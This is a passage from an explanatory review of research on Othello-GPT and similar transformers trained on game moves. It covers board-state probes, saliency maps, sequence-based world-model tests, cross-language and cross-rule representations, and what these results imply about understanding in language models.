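| F3 to black | C5, C6, D6, E3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| D5 to black | E3, F2, G2 | 0.33 | −0.08 |

The two squares that make E3 legal stand out. The other squares have small values even in a perfect model, because an edit that adds or removes other legal moves changes E3's share of the probability.

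In the published maps for the synthetic model, the squares that make the move legal have high saliency, and other squares nearly always have less. Li and colleagues suggest that an experienced Othello player could guess from the maps what the model had learned to do.

The maps miss some squares that matter. If a move captures two discs in a line, flipping the farther one leaves the move legal because the nearer one is still enclosed, so only the nearer one shows up on the map. If a move captures along two lines, no single edit makes it illegal, and all the squares involved may look unimportant. Li and colleagues describe both problems and leave them for future work.

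In the championship model's maps, the squares that make a move legal usually have high saliency, but so do many others. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of strategy, because expert moves depend on features of the whole board. A model that predicts expert play should respond to distant discs, because if turning one over makes another move more attractive, the original move should become less probable even though it is still legal.

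But an inaccurate representation could produce the same saliency maps. The edits rely on a probe, and this model's probe makes several times as many mistakes as the other model's. An edit aimed at one square may well disturb others, or alter the activations in a way that makes all the predictions less reliable. High saliency on unrelated squares would then reflect the edit rather than what determined the network's prediction. Li and colleagues also show only example positions, with no statistic over many games, and report no test of how well the model plays.

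I expect strategy explains part of the pattern, since the model trained only on purposeful moves, but the maps cannot show how much.

Li and colleagues propose comparing the maps with those of an Othello program that takes the real board as input, which would be a fairer test. If the championship model's extra squares also matter to a strong program, noise is an unlikely explanation for them.

### Two move orders, one board

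A network can predict legal moves well without tracking the state of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. Any column that isn't full is a legal move. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a model that always gives every column the same probability predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

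They therefore test longer continuations. The idea comes from automata theory, where a game is a set of states with rules for moving between them. Two move lists that lead to the same state must allow exactly the same continuations. If they lead to different states, the Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that some continuation is legal after one and not after the other, though that continuation may be many moves long.

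The compression test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two move sequences that lead to the same board. For example, F4, F3, E3 and E3, F3, F4 produce the same position, in which White may play only D3 or F5. Vafa and colleagues count a move as accepted if the network gives it a probability above 1%. A network that gives F5 a probability of 40% after one sequence and 0.5% after the other accepts it only after the first, so it fails on this board. In the full test, they sample 30 complete continuations that the network accepts after one sequence and check every move in them after the other. The network fails on that board if it doesn't accept even one of these moves after the second sequence. Compression precision is the share of boards on which the network passes.

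The distinction test uses two different boards. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the sets of continuations that are legal from each, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ the sets that the network accepts after the corresponding move lists. The true boundary $B_W$ contains the shortest continuations in $W_1$ but not in $W_2$, and $B_M$ is the same thing for the network. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B_W \cap (M_1 \setminus M_2)|}{|B_W|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_M \cap (W_1 \setminus W_2)|}{|B_M|}.$$

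After the moves F4, F3, Black can play C5, D6, E3 or F2. After F4, F5, the legal moves are C6, D6, E6, F6 and G6. Looking one move ahead, we can distinguish the first board from the second by C5, E3 and F2, which are legal only on the first. If a network identifies the legal moves correctly on the second board, but on the first accepts D6, E3, F2 and the illegal move C4, it has found two of the three distinguishing moves, so its recall is 2/3. Its predictions would make E3, F2 and C4 the distinguishing moves, and two of those are correct, so its precision is also 2/3.

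Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to the models from the original study:

| | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic model's scores are strong evidence, obtained without probing or editing the model, that it tracks the board. But they mostly cover openings. To find different move sequences that lead to the same board, the researchers simulated 1,000 random games and looked for boards that at least two games reached. Random games rarely reach the same board after the first several moves.

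The 1% threshold makes the championship model's scores harder to interpret. The synthetic model learned to give legal moves equal probabilities, usually well above 1%, and illegal moves almost none, so few of its probabilities lie near the threshold. The championship model also learned to give bad legal moves low probabilities. The true distinguishing continuations come from random play and contain many such moves. A perfect predictor of expert games would therefore reject these continuations and have low recall, even if it encoded the rules exactly.

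Strategy alone does not explain the zero for compression, since a good move stays good however the players reached the board. But 30 continuations from an opening contain roughly 1,500 moves. If the probability of just one move in 2,000 fell from slightly above 1% to slightly below it, more than half of the boards would fail. These small differences may help predict human games, because move order carries information about the players. Karvonen's chess models, for instance, represent the players' skill. A score of exactly zero still suggests that the championship model's predictions depend on move order far more than the synthetic model's do, but it doesn't mean that the championship model fails to represent the board.

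Balogh and Jelasity criticise the threshold as ad hoc. Vafa and colleagues varied it for networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, and their conclusions held. But for a network trained on random walks, lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.0001% raised compression from 0.46 to 0.99 and cut recall from 1.00 to 0.11, so a single score can be misleading.

### Detours

Vafa and colleagues also ran a test that needs no threshold. The network plays out a game, but at each move there is a fixed chance that the researchers replace its choice with another legal move, either a random one or the one the network ranks lowest (an "adversarial detour"). The table gives the percentage of games that stay legal to the end.

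| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship, random detours | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Championship, adversarial detours | 100 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Synthetic, random detours | 100 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 99 |
| Synthetic, adversarial detours | 100 | 98 | 99 | 96 | 97 |

They conclude that the championship model "fails immediately". It clearly does worse than the synthetic model, but the 100% in the first column exaggerates how badly it fails. A network that always plays its top choice from the same start repeats the same game, so without detours this column may reflect very few distinct games. Across human games, the model's top move is illegal 5.17% of the time. At that rate, only about 4% of 60-move games would stay legal.

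A rough calculation suggests how much damage the detours themselves do. With a 1% chance at each of 60 moves, 55% of games contain no detour. Suppose the model never errs before the first detour and errs at its usual rate of 5.17% afterwards. The share of legal games would then be

$$0.99^{60} + \sum_{i=1}^{60} 0.99^{\,i-1}\,(0.01)\,(0.9483)^{60-i} \approx 0.55 + 0.12 = 0.67,$$

close to the observed 66% and 70%. A rare detour thus seems to take the model off a line it knows well and return it to its ordinary error rate.

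The model completes fewer legal games when the researchers replace moves more often. When they replace half the moves, the model chooses about 30 itself. An error rate of 5.17% per move would leave about 20% of games legal, but only 0–1% are, which implies an error rate of around 14% or more. This is hard to reconcile with Rohekar and colleagues' finding that the same kind of model made only about 5% illegal predictions on random games. The synthetic model does not have this problem, whichever moves the researchers substitute.

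### Equal numbers of games

Among these Othello studies, only Yuan and Søgaard directly compare the two kinds of training set at the same size. They trained seven architectures (GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on different amounts of data from both original sets. The table gives the range of error rates across the seven when they started from random weights. An error means that the model's top predicted move is illegal.

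| Training games | Championship (%) | Synthetic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20.9–49.8 | 35.6–73.6 |
| 20,000 | 4.8–17.7 | 23.7–37.8 |
| About 120,000 (full set) | 3.6–5.7 | |
| 200,000 | | 13.6–21.2 |
| 2 million | | 7.7–16.3 |
| About 20 million (full set) | | below 0.1 |

When trained on 20,000 games, all seven architectures make fewer illegal predictions with championship games than with random ones. Even with 2 million random games, they make more illegal predictions than with the full championship set. Training on random games therefore gives better legality only with far more data.

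However, Yuan and Søgaard test each network on the kind of game it was trained on. Human games repeat popular openings, and a familiar position often has one obvious reply. A network can score well by memorising these replies, even if it represents the board poorly or not at all. The two networks therefore differ in their test games as much as in their training games, and the comparison would be more informative if each were also tested on the other kind.

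Some training runs also appear to have been less successful than others. Bart makes more errors with 2 million random games (16.3%) than with 200,000 (14.2%), and the error rates of all seven architectures fall at least 77-fold between 2 million games and the full set. Yuan and Søgaard used default training settings throughout, which may have suited some amounts of data better than others.

Pretraining the networks on ordinary text before training them on Othello games usually didn't help and sometimes hurt. GPT-2's error on the full championship set was 13.6% with pretraining and 5.6% without it. Larger versions of the same architecture did better.

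In another of their tests, the networks produce two moves at a time. Error rates for networks without pretraining rise to 21.9–28.1% on the full championship set and to 2.8–5.5% on the full synthetic set. The synthetic figures are surprisingly high, because a network that errs on fewer than 0.1% of single moves should err on fewer than about 0.2% of pairs if it plays one move and then the next. Vafa and colleagues also found that the original synthetic model finished whole games legally. The two-move test probably measures, at least in part, how well the networks handle an unfamiliar output format, as well as how far ahead they can track the board.

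### Aligning different networks

Yuan and Søgaard also compared the networks' internal representations. They wanted evidence that didn't depend on probes, which can pick up spurious correlations and say little about how the information fits together. Their method comes from research on translation, where a linear map can line up the word vectors of two languages. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the final-layer activations of two networks on the same partial games, they look for the map

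$$W^{*} = \arg\min_W \lVert W F_1 - F_2 \rVert.$$

The supervised version fits the map $W$ to matching positions from 1,000 games. The unsupervised version doesn't use information about which activations belong to the same position. Instead, a second network is trained to distinguish mapped activations from real ones, and the map is adjusted until that network can no longer do so. Both versions then refine the map by repeatedly pairing the closest vectors. The score is the average cosine similarity after mapping, times 100.

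For GPT-2 and Bart, the supervised score is 81.4 with championship training and 93.1 with synthetic training. The unsupervised scores are almost as high, at 80.3 and 91.3. The highest score for any pair is 97.2. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, because networks with different architectures converge on similar features without board labels.

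The similarity is real, but it may not involve the board state. Two networks could align well just because both represent the latest move, the move number and the list of occupied squares. The final layer is also a poor place to compare networks, because only a linear step separates it from the scores for possible moves. Networks that make similar predictions will tend to have similar activations there, even if they compute those predictions differently.

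The aligned networks were each trained on only 20,000 games. After training on that many synthetic games, GPT-2's top prediction is illegal 26.8% of the time and Bart's 31.7%. Networks with such error rates can hardly represent the board accurately, yet their alignment score is above 90. High alignment is evidently possible without the kind of board representation that probes find in the synthetic model.

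### Number, coverage and aim

The championship model may do worse because it was trained on too few games, because those games cover too few kinds of position, or because the players chose their moves to win. None of the Othello experiments separates all three explanations.

The number of games probably explains much of the difference in legality and probe accuracy. The weak copy of Othello-GPT in the 2024 autoencoder report was trained on 640,000 random games. It made illegal predictions about as often as the championship model and had a similar probe error, though that error was measured with a linear probe. So a shortage of data can produce errors of this size even when the games involve no strategy.

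Karvonen suspected the same cause and tested it in chess, where far more human games are available. He trained an eight-layer network with 25 million parameters, about the size of Othello-GPT, on 16 million games from the website Lichess. Linear probes classified 99.1% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% for an untrained network, and a 16-layer network reached 99.6%. He also erased pieces from the internal board by subtracting a probe direction. The smaller network's moves were then legal on the edited board 90.4% of the time, up from 41.0% without the edit. A network can therefore learn an accurate, usable board from purposeful play. Karvonen didn't train a network on a small set of chess games for comparison, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the extra games contributed.

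More games do not always help if they cover similar positions. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on routes through Manhattan. Distinction recall was 0.20 after training on 2.9 million shortest routes, 0.24 on 31 million routes with simulated traffic, and 1.00 on 91 million random walks. Recall barely rose between the first two, despite about ten times as many routes and a much larger network, but it rose sharply with random walks, which were only about three times as numerous as the traffic routes. Random walks include streets and turns that efficient routes avoid, just as random Othello games include positions that good players avoid. Coverage need not be complete, however, since the synthetic Othello model still predicted legal moves almost perfectly when its training set left out a quarter of the game tree.

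Balogh and Jelasity compared equal numbers of games in chess, 500,000 random and 500,000 high-quality. They had each network play Black against an opponent that made only legal moves, starting from openings in the network's own training set, and counted the games in which the network eventually made an illegal move. Against random moves, this occurred in 95.4% of games after training on random games and 82.3% after training on high-quality ones. When the opponent played the legal move that the network rated highest, the figures were 41.9% and 51.3%, so neither kind of data is clearly better at this size.

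With training on 16 million human games, the failure rate against random moves fell to 10.7%, but it rose to 49.5% when the games began with 30 random moves by each side. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that training on human games makes a network look more reliable than it is, because the network's own good moves keep it in familiar positions. The championship model's perfect score without detours fits this explanation.

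They also tried to remove the influence of strategy while keeping the same positions, by training networks on human games to predict all legal moves equally. This did not make the networks more reliable. Against random moves, the failure rate with training on the 16 million human games rose from 10.7% to 91.4%. Networks trained to rate all legal moves equally do not favour moves that lead to familiar positions, and many of them failed abruptly once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. The new target therefore also changed which positions the networks reached, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of strategy.

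The missing comparison would be fairly simple to run in Othello. Researchers could train the original architecture on 112,000 random games, then apply the same mine/theirs probes to this model and the championship model, testing both on random and championship games. They could also train a model on 20 million games in which an Othello program plays to win, to see whether the model's board representation stays inaccurate when data is plentiful.

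## Does the board representation carry over to new rules, vocabularies and tasks?

Othello-GPT learned only to predict the next move in one game, written in one notation. Its internal board could be a general description of the position, or it could work only under those conditions. To find out, researchers have written the same games in several vocabularies, mixed games played under different rules, and retrained move-predicting networks on other tasks.

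### Several languages for one game

In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) translated the original study's random games into artificial languages that use different tokens for the same moves. They assigned each game a language at random and trained a network the size of Othello-GPT to continue each game in its assigned language.

The simplest languages, called atomic, have one token per move. Split languages use one to three tokens per move. Compositional languages write the column and the row separately, so that A1, A2, B1 becomes A, 1, A, 2, B, 1.

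To see whether two languages share a board representation, the researchers trained a nonlinear probe at layer 6 on games in one language and applied it unchanged to games in the other. Within a single language, such a probe gets about 97% of squares right. Across languages, its accuracy depends on the number of anchor tokens, which mean the same thing in both languages:

| Anchor tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
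|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic and atomic | 53% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Atomic and split | 47% | 47% | 73% | 97% |
| Atomic and compositional | 51% | 59% | 67% | 97% |

Always answering "empty" gives about 47% accuracy, and finding every empty square but guessing the colours gives about 73%. So without anchor tokens, a probe trained on one language barely distinguishes occupied squares from empty ones in the other. With four anchor tokens, it works as well as it does in its own language.

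Anchor tokens probably help because each has a single embedding. If D3 has the same token in both languages, the network starts from the same vector in both, which may lead the later blocks to process the rest of the board in the same way. The effect also spreads indirectly. In one network, one language shared four tokens with a second and four others with a third. Probes carried over between the second and third languages with 97% accuracy, even though those two had no tokens in common.

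Adding more languages does not have the same effect. In networks with 20 or 100 atomic languages and no anchor tokens, the languages formed clusters. Probes worked well within a cluster and badly between clusters.

Edits to the board representation gave matching results. With a probe from the wrong language, Hua and colleagues got 2.75 errors per edit in an unaligned network, no better than the 2.68 from the null intervention. In an aligned network, the wrong-language probe gave 0.20 errors per edit, compared with 0.19 for the probe from the right language.

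Some probes recovered the board in split or compositional games almost perfectly, except that every disc had the wrong colour. The researchers counted these boards as correct, since they contain the same information. The mine/theirs code may explain the reversal. If two languages share the board directions but mark the turn with opposite signs, a probe for black and white will get every colour reversed.

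### The same geometry in another direction

When a probe fails across languages, the two sets of board directions must differ, but they may still have the same arrangement. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) tested this on a network that learned both ordinary Othello, called Classic, and Iago, a version with the same rules and tokens but with the square each token stands for shuffled.

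For each square and label, they compared the linear probe's direction in Classic with its direction in Iago. The average cosine similarity was 0.03, about the same as for unrelated directions. They then looked for the rotation that best maps one set onto the other. If the rows of $W_C$ and $W_I$ are the 192 directions for the two games, it is

$$R^{*} = \arg\min_{R^{\top}R = I}\ \lVert W_C R - W_I \rVert .$$

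After rotation, the similarity was 0.98.

A rotation in 512 dimensions has enough freedom to make even unrelated sets of 192 directions look alike. Chawla and colleagues got 0.68 for shuffled probes, so the rise from 0.68 to 0.98 matters more than the rise from 0.03. A rotation preserves angles, so a close match means that the angle between the directions for any two squares is nearly the same in both games.

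They also tested the network's behaviour, with a score that compares its predictions $Q$ to the ideal predictions $P$ and to a uniform guess $U$ over all moves:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,U)} .$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. A perfect network scores 1, a uniform guess scores 0, and confident mistakes give a negative score. The researchers fed in Classic games, rotated the residual stream partway through, and checked whether the network predicted the same moves in Iago's tokens. A single rotation, fitted to activations from all layers together, gave nearly perfect predictions when applied at any layer from 1 to 7. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9. At layer 8 the rotation worked well only for the first moves, presumably because no blocks remain after that layer to continue the computation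 in Iago's coordinates.

The network builds the same structure from either vocabulary, but it may store the two boards in separate places. A board needs only 128 independent directions, so two separate copies would fit in a 512-dimensional residual stream, and a rotation could map one onto the other.

The result also suggests another explanation for the failures in *mOthello*. Hua and colleagues concluded that networks without anchor tokens do not learn a representation common to all languages, but they applied their probes without a rotation. Their networks may have encoded matching boards along different directions, as the Iago network does. The set-ups differ, however, because Iago reuses Classic's tokens with new meanings, while the atomic languages have separate tokens.

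### Practice in one language does not always help another

Hua and colleagues also asked whether a network that improves in one language improves in the others. They first trained networks on 460,000 games with the same three opening moves, which left room for improvement on other openings. They then fine-tuned the networks, or trained them further, on 102,000 games with varied openings, all written in just one of the languages.

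In networks with eight anchor tokens, the board representations of the two languages matched closely, but legal play improved only in the language used for fine-tuning and got worse in the other. The researchers then changed the original training so that the network read moves in either language but always predicted them in a third vocabulary. With this change, legal play improved as much in the second atomic language as in the first. The gain was somewhat smaller with split and compositional languages.

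The output step may explain the difference. Each language normally has its own output tokens, and cross-entropy training on one language lowers the probability of every other language's tokens. Fine-tuning could therefore worsen the second language's output even while the shared board representation improves. A common output vocabulary removes this conflict.

### Different rules in one network

In the rest of *MetaOthello*, Chawla and colleagues kept the tokens fixed and changed the rules. They used two variants:

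- In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs of a captured line flip. If A1 encloses the discs from B1 to G1 against H1, only B1 and G1 change colour. The starting position and the test for legal moves are those of Othello.
- In DelFlank, the starting discs are spread out, a player may move next to any disc of their own colour, and captured discs disappear from the board.

NoMidFlip gives the same board as Othello until someone captures three or more discs in a line. DelFlank differs much more.

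The researchers trained networks on mixtures of two versions of Othello, with 20 million random games of each. All the networks predicted moves almost ideally, with $\alpha$ above 0.98. In the mixed networks, the Classic and NoMidFlip probes had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and later layers. The similarity between the Classic and DelFlank probes was about 0.67, but it rose above 0.90 in most layers after rotation.

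Chawla and colleagues then edited boards by adding probe directions at all eight layers, as in the earlier vector-addition edits. A Classic probe changed the predicted moves in games of either variant almost as well as that variant's own probe did. They conclude that the network reuses one board representation for both games.

For NoMidFlip, the directions are so similar that the edits were almost certain to work. The DelFlank result is more surprising, but an edit along a direction with a similarity of 0.67 still has about two thirds of its strength in the right direction. The researchers also say that editing every layer may push harder than necessary, and a strong enough push could hide a partial mismatch. The edits show that the two codes overlap enough to affect the same computation, but not that they are interchangeable.

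### Move lists that fit two games

The same list of moves can be legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but produce different boards. If $V_g$ is the set of legal moves in game $g$ after the moves $s$, the best prediction for the next move $x$ is

$$P(x\mid s) = \sum_{g} P(g\mid s)\,\frac{[x\in V_g]}{|V_g|},$$

where the bracket is 1 if $x$ is legal in $g$ and 0 otherwise. The probability $P(g\mid s)$ comes from Bayes' rule. With equal numbers of games in training, it is proportional to the product of $1/|V_g|$ over all the moves so far. A network that predicts well therefore needs information about both boards and about which game is more likely.

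Two probes can read different contents for a square from the same activations only if their directions differ. Chawla and colleagues found that the probe directions for Classic and NoMidFlip differ most on the squares where the two games' boards most often disagree. At layer 8, the probability that the boards disagree on a square explains 95% of the variation in how much the directions differ. The directions for "empty" are nearly the same, as expected, because both games fill the same squares.

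Linear probes could also read which game was more likely. Through layer 4 they did no better than a probe that received only the list of moves, but from layer 5 their estimates were about 90% accurate. To find where this information comes from, the researchers measured how strongly the stream favoured the correct game before and after each component:

1. The first three blocks supply only a weak signal, about 19% of what is present after the fourth.
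2. The fourth block's MLP strengthens it roughly fivefold. On squares where the two boards disagree, this MLP writes a signal that favours the correct game's version of the square. It writes almost nothing about the other squares.
3. Attention in the fifth block adds the largest single increase, and nearly all of it depends on one head. Setting this head's output to zero lowers the margin for the correct game by 1.77, compared with 0.17 for the next most important head in the block.
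4. The fifth block's MLP then strengthens the preference further. Removing it lowers the margin by 1.16.

To test whether this path controls the predictions, the researchers steered its components on move lists consistent with both games. Among next moves legal in only one of the two games, they measured the share of probability that went to moves legal in Classic. The share was 0.48 without steering, 0.68 when they steered towards Classic and 0.01 when they steered towards NoMidFlip. Steering the next most important head instead did not change the share.

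The path clearly affects which rules the network applies, though its weaker effect in Classic's direction suggests that other components matter too. The path matters only in a minority of cases. Disabling it lowered the total probability of legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, and raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.01% to 1.15%.

The network treats Classic Othello and DelFlank differently. DelFlank allows so many moves that a random game soon includes one that is illegal in Classic. Of 20 million DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to be legal in both games after five moves and 19 after ten, since the number falls by a factor of four with each move. A longer sequence of moves that is legal in both games is therefore almost certainly from Classic, so the network gains very little in training from tracking the DelFlank board for it.

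On such lists, the Classic probe at layer 5 was right about 99% of the time and the DelFlank probe about 67%. Steering at layer 5, which works for NoMidFlip, had almost no effect. Steering at layers 2 and 3 moved the predictions strongly towards DelFlank and made the DelFlank board easier to decode in later layers. For example, steering at layer 2 raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy at layer 5 from 67.1% to 77.4%. The network seems to select Classic in its early blocks and then compute mainly the Classic board.

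These experiments used one network size, only equal mixtures, and one training run per network. It is not known how common a second game must be before the network stops tracking its board.

### New tasks from a few examples

The networks in *MetaOthello* learned both games from the start. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked what a network does with its knowledge of Othello when it later learns something else. Some of these researchers had devised the earlier sequence tests, which examined networks only on the game they had learned.

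Their method measures a network's inductive bias, meaning the way it generalises when the examples leave many possibilities open. They gave every board a label of 0 or 1 at random and fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled move lists. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels and compared the resulting predictions on other move lists. Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the prediction for moves $x$ after fine-tuning on the dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ the board they produce. The two scores are

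$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\left[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\right],$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-\Pr\left[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\right].$$

R-IB is high if the model makes the same prediction for move lists that lead to the same board, and D-IB is high if its predictions for different boards are unrelated. The researchers rescaled both so that 1 is ideal and 0 is uninformative.

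The five kinds of network tested included a 12-layer transformer trained to predict moves, whose top move was legal 99.9% of the time. Copies that started from random weights were fine-tuned as a control.

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained on Othello | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
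| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Learning Othello lowered D-IB in every case and did not raise the transformer's R-IB. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks do not use the board as the basis for learning new tasks.

They suspected that the networks group boards by their legal moves instead. To check, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and for pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 on the first group and 0.625 on the second. The other four networks also separated boards less well when the legal moves were the same.

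In another test, they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong in places, but its legal moves often matched those of the true board. Early in the game, random mistakes would seldom leave the legal moves unchanged. After F4 and F3, for example, changing the colour of any one of the six discs changes the set of legal moves. The networks had apparently learned the squares that matter for the next move better than the rest.

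### What the low scores measure

But the preference for boards with different legal moves cannot explain most of the low D-IB scores. The transformer scores 0.624 over all pairs of different boards and 0.625 over those with different legal moves. If both figures come from the same random pairs, at most about 1% of pairs have the same legal moves. A network that grouped boards only by legal moves would then separate nearly all pairs and score close to 1.

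Similarity between boards may explain more. The test's 210 openings all consist of the same ten moves in different orders, so many of the boards differ on only a few squares. A network that stores each square along its own direction will have similar activations for similar boards. After 100 examples with random labels, it will tend to give such boards the same label, so an accurate linear board code could lower D-IB. Boards with the same legal moves are probably also more alike on average, which could account for part of the gap between 0.458 and 0.625.

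Tasks that depend on the contents of the board give a different picture. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the same networks to report which colour had more discs, whether Black had more discs in the top or the bottom half, and whether Black had more discs along the edge. The transformer's accuracy was:

| Task | Untrained start | After learning Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Colour with more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
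| Balance of the two halves | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Balance along the edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Learning Othello first also helped the other four networks on all three tasks. Counting colours requires information even about discs that don't affect the next move, so these gains would be hard to explain if the networks had kept only the set of legal moves.

Vafa and colleagues argue that networks with better inductive-bias scores do better on the new tasks, citing correlations between accuracy and the ratio $\text{R-IB}/(1-\text{D-IB})$. But they report the correlations without signs. Calculated from the published scores of all ten networks, the correlations are about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for the three tasks, so higher ratios went with lower accuracy. The untrained RNN has a far higher ratio than the others and accounts for much of this pattern, but the correlations stay negative without it. The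 measure therefore doesn't predict how useful a network's knowledge of the board will be, at least on these tasks.

### Why the network learns squares it does not need yet

The finding that the network represents some squares better than others does not depend on D-IB. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained a transformer on random Othello games and compared the accuracy of linear probes on the squares that affect which next moves are legal in a given position with their accuracy on the remaining squares. The probes were more accurate on the squares that affect legal moves at every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

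The network represents the second group even though training rewards only the prediction of the next move. Rofin and colleagues attribute this to the paths through which a prediction error can change the weights. For example, if a disc is irrelevant to the move after position 20, the error in predicting that move does not train the network to store the disc. But attention heads at later positions read the vector at position 20, so an error at move 25 can. The network also uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute a square's contents where they matter, it will tend to compute them elsewhere too.

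To measure these influences, the researchers retrained the network with the same random seed and order of games. At every step, they split the update into its three sources and calculated how far each moved the activations along a probe's direction towards their final values. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals, where positive values mean that the source helped to build the representation.

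| Source of the update | Squares that affect the next move | Other squares |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the next move | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Later positions reading this one | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Weights shared across positions | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct influence is indistinguishable from zero for squares that do not affect the next move. The network learns these squares mostly because it shares its weights across positions, and partly because of later moves.

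This is consistent with the near-perfect probes, which make so few mistakes that most could be on squares that do not matter yet. Probes also get far more training information than the networks in the inductive-bias test. A probe trains on about 100,000 samples with the contents of every square labeled, and it can find a direction even if the signal along it is weak. A network fine-tuned on 100 arbitrary labels lacks this guidance, so it will probably rely on whatever differs most between its activations.

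Layer depth may add to the difference, because a new task usually takes its output from the last layer, where the gap between the two groups of squares is widest. If so, fine-tuning from a middle layer should separate boards with the same legal moves better than fine-tuning from the last layer.

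## What Othello-GPT is taken to show about understanding in language models

Most people who cite Othello-GPT are arguing about language models. In an essay for The Gradient, Kenneth Li explains that he and his colleagues wanted to test the claim that a model which only guesses the next word cannot learn what words mean, and performs well only because it has memorised surface statistics. Li traces the philosophical argument to *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. He takes a phrase from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, when he asks whether a network is "haphazardly stitching together" such statistics.

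The view that Othello-GPT is evidence of understanding in language models combines two claims. The first is that a network can model the process that produces its data, and the second is that a network with such a model attaches meaning to its words. Probes and edits to the network's activations test the first claim. Applying their results to the second requires a theory of meaning, because on some theories a network could model that process in detail and still attach no meaning to its words.

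Around the time the first Othello study appeared, a 2022 survey asked language researchers whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, and about half said yes (cited in Mitchell 2025, *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that text is a projection of the world and that networks learn a compressed, usable representation of the world from it. Others think the models look up patterns from their training data and adapt them to new queries, which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2023), in *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, reports as "approximate retrieval".

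### The crow and the prank

Li credits the parable of the crow and its birdseed board to Wattenberg. Once the players find the seeds, they watch the crow during their next game. After each move, the crow nudges another seed into place, then looks over the parts of the grid that could affect the next move. One player distracts it and rearranges some seeds. When the crow looks back, it calls a move that is legal only in the rearranged position.

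Li concludes that the crow relies on more than surface statistics and has a model of the game that people can read and use to steer it. But the crow may not know what makes a good move, what it means to play a game, or that winning makes people happy, and Li declines to say whether it understands anything or is intelligent.

The prank stands for the board edits, but it makes them look simpler than they were. The crow has one grid of seeds, and nothing moves a seed back after the prank. Othello-GPT has a vector for every earlier move, and its attention heads use those vectors to restore the old disc. A closer parable would give the crow a separate grid for each move and have it correct the latest grid using the others. Li writes that the later layers predict moves from the edited activations alone, but he and his colleagues achieved this only by repeating the edit at several layers.

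A reader of Mitchell's post raises a more basic objection. Every list of moves leads to exactly one board, so a match between activations and board is itself a statistical relation, and the reader asks how finding one could count against the statistical view. The objection works against evidence from probing alone, but it is weaker against evidence from edits, because when the activations are edited to represent a board that no game can reach, the network still predicts that board's legal moves. One could still call the learned link between discs and legal moves statistical, but it links moves to a board, whereas surface statistics in Li's sense link moves to other moves.

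### From a world model to "some extent" of understanding

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain team, drew a bolder conclusion in *Does AI Understand the World?* (2023), a letter in his newsletter, The Batch. He first cautions that there is no agreed scientific test for whether a system really understands, so the question is one for philosophy. He then calls Othello-GPT "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models". He says the network discovered the 8×8 board and the rules behind the moves. He has little doubt that language models trained on human text build world models too, and he thinks these world models are complex enough to say that the language models understand the world to some extent.

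Othello-GPT supports only the first part of this argument. For text, Ng relies on other evidence, such as models that learn to follow instructions in English and can then follow them in other languages. He finds this hard to explain unless the models understand the world. The experiments with several Othello languages suggest some caution about that example, because two languages could share a board representation even when training on one worsened play in the other. A shared model of the world therefore does not always lead to helpful transfer between languages.

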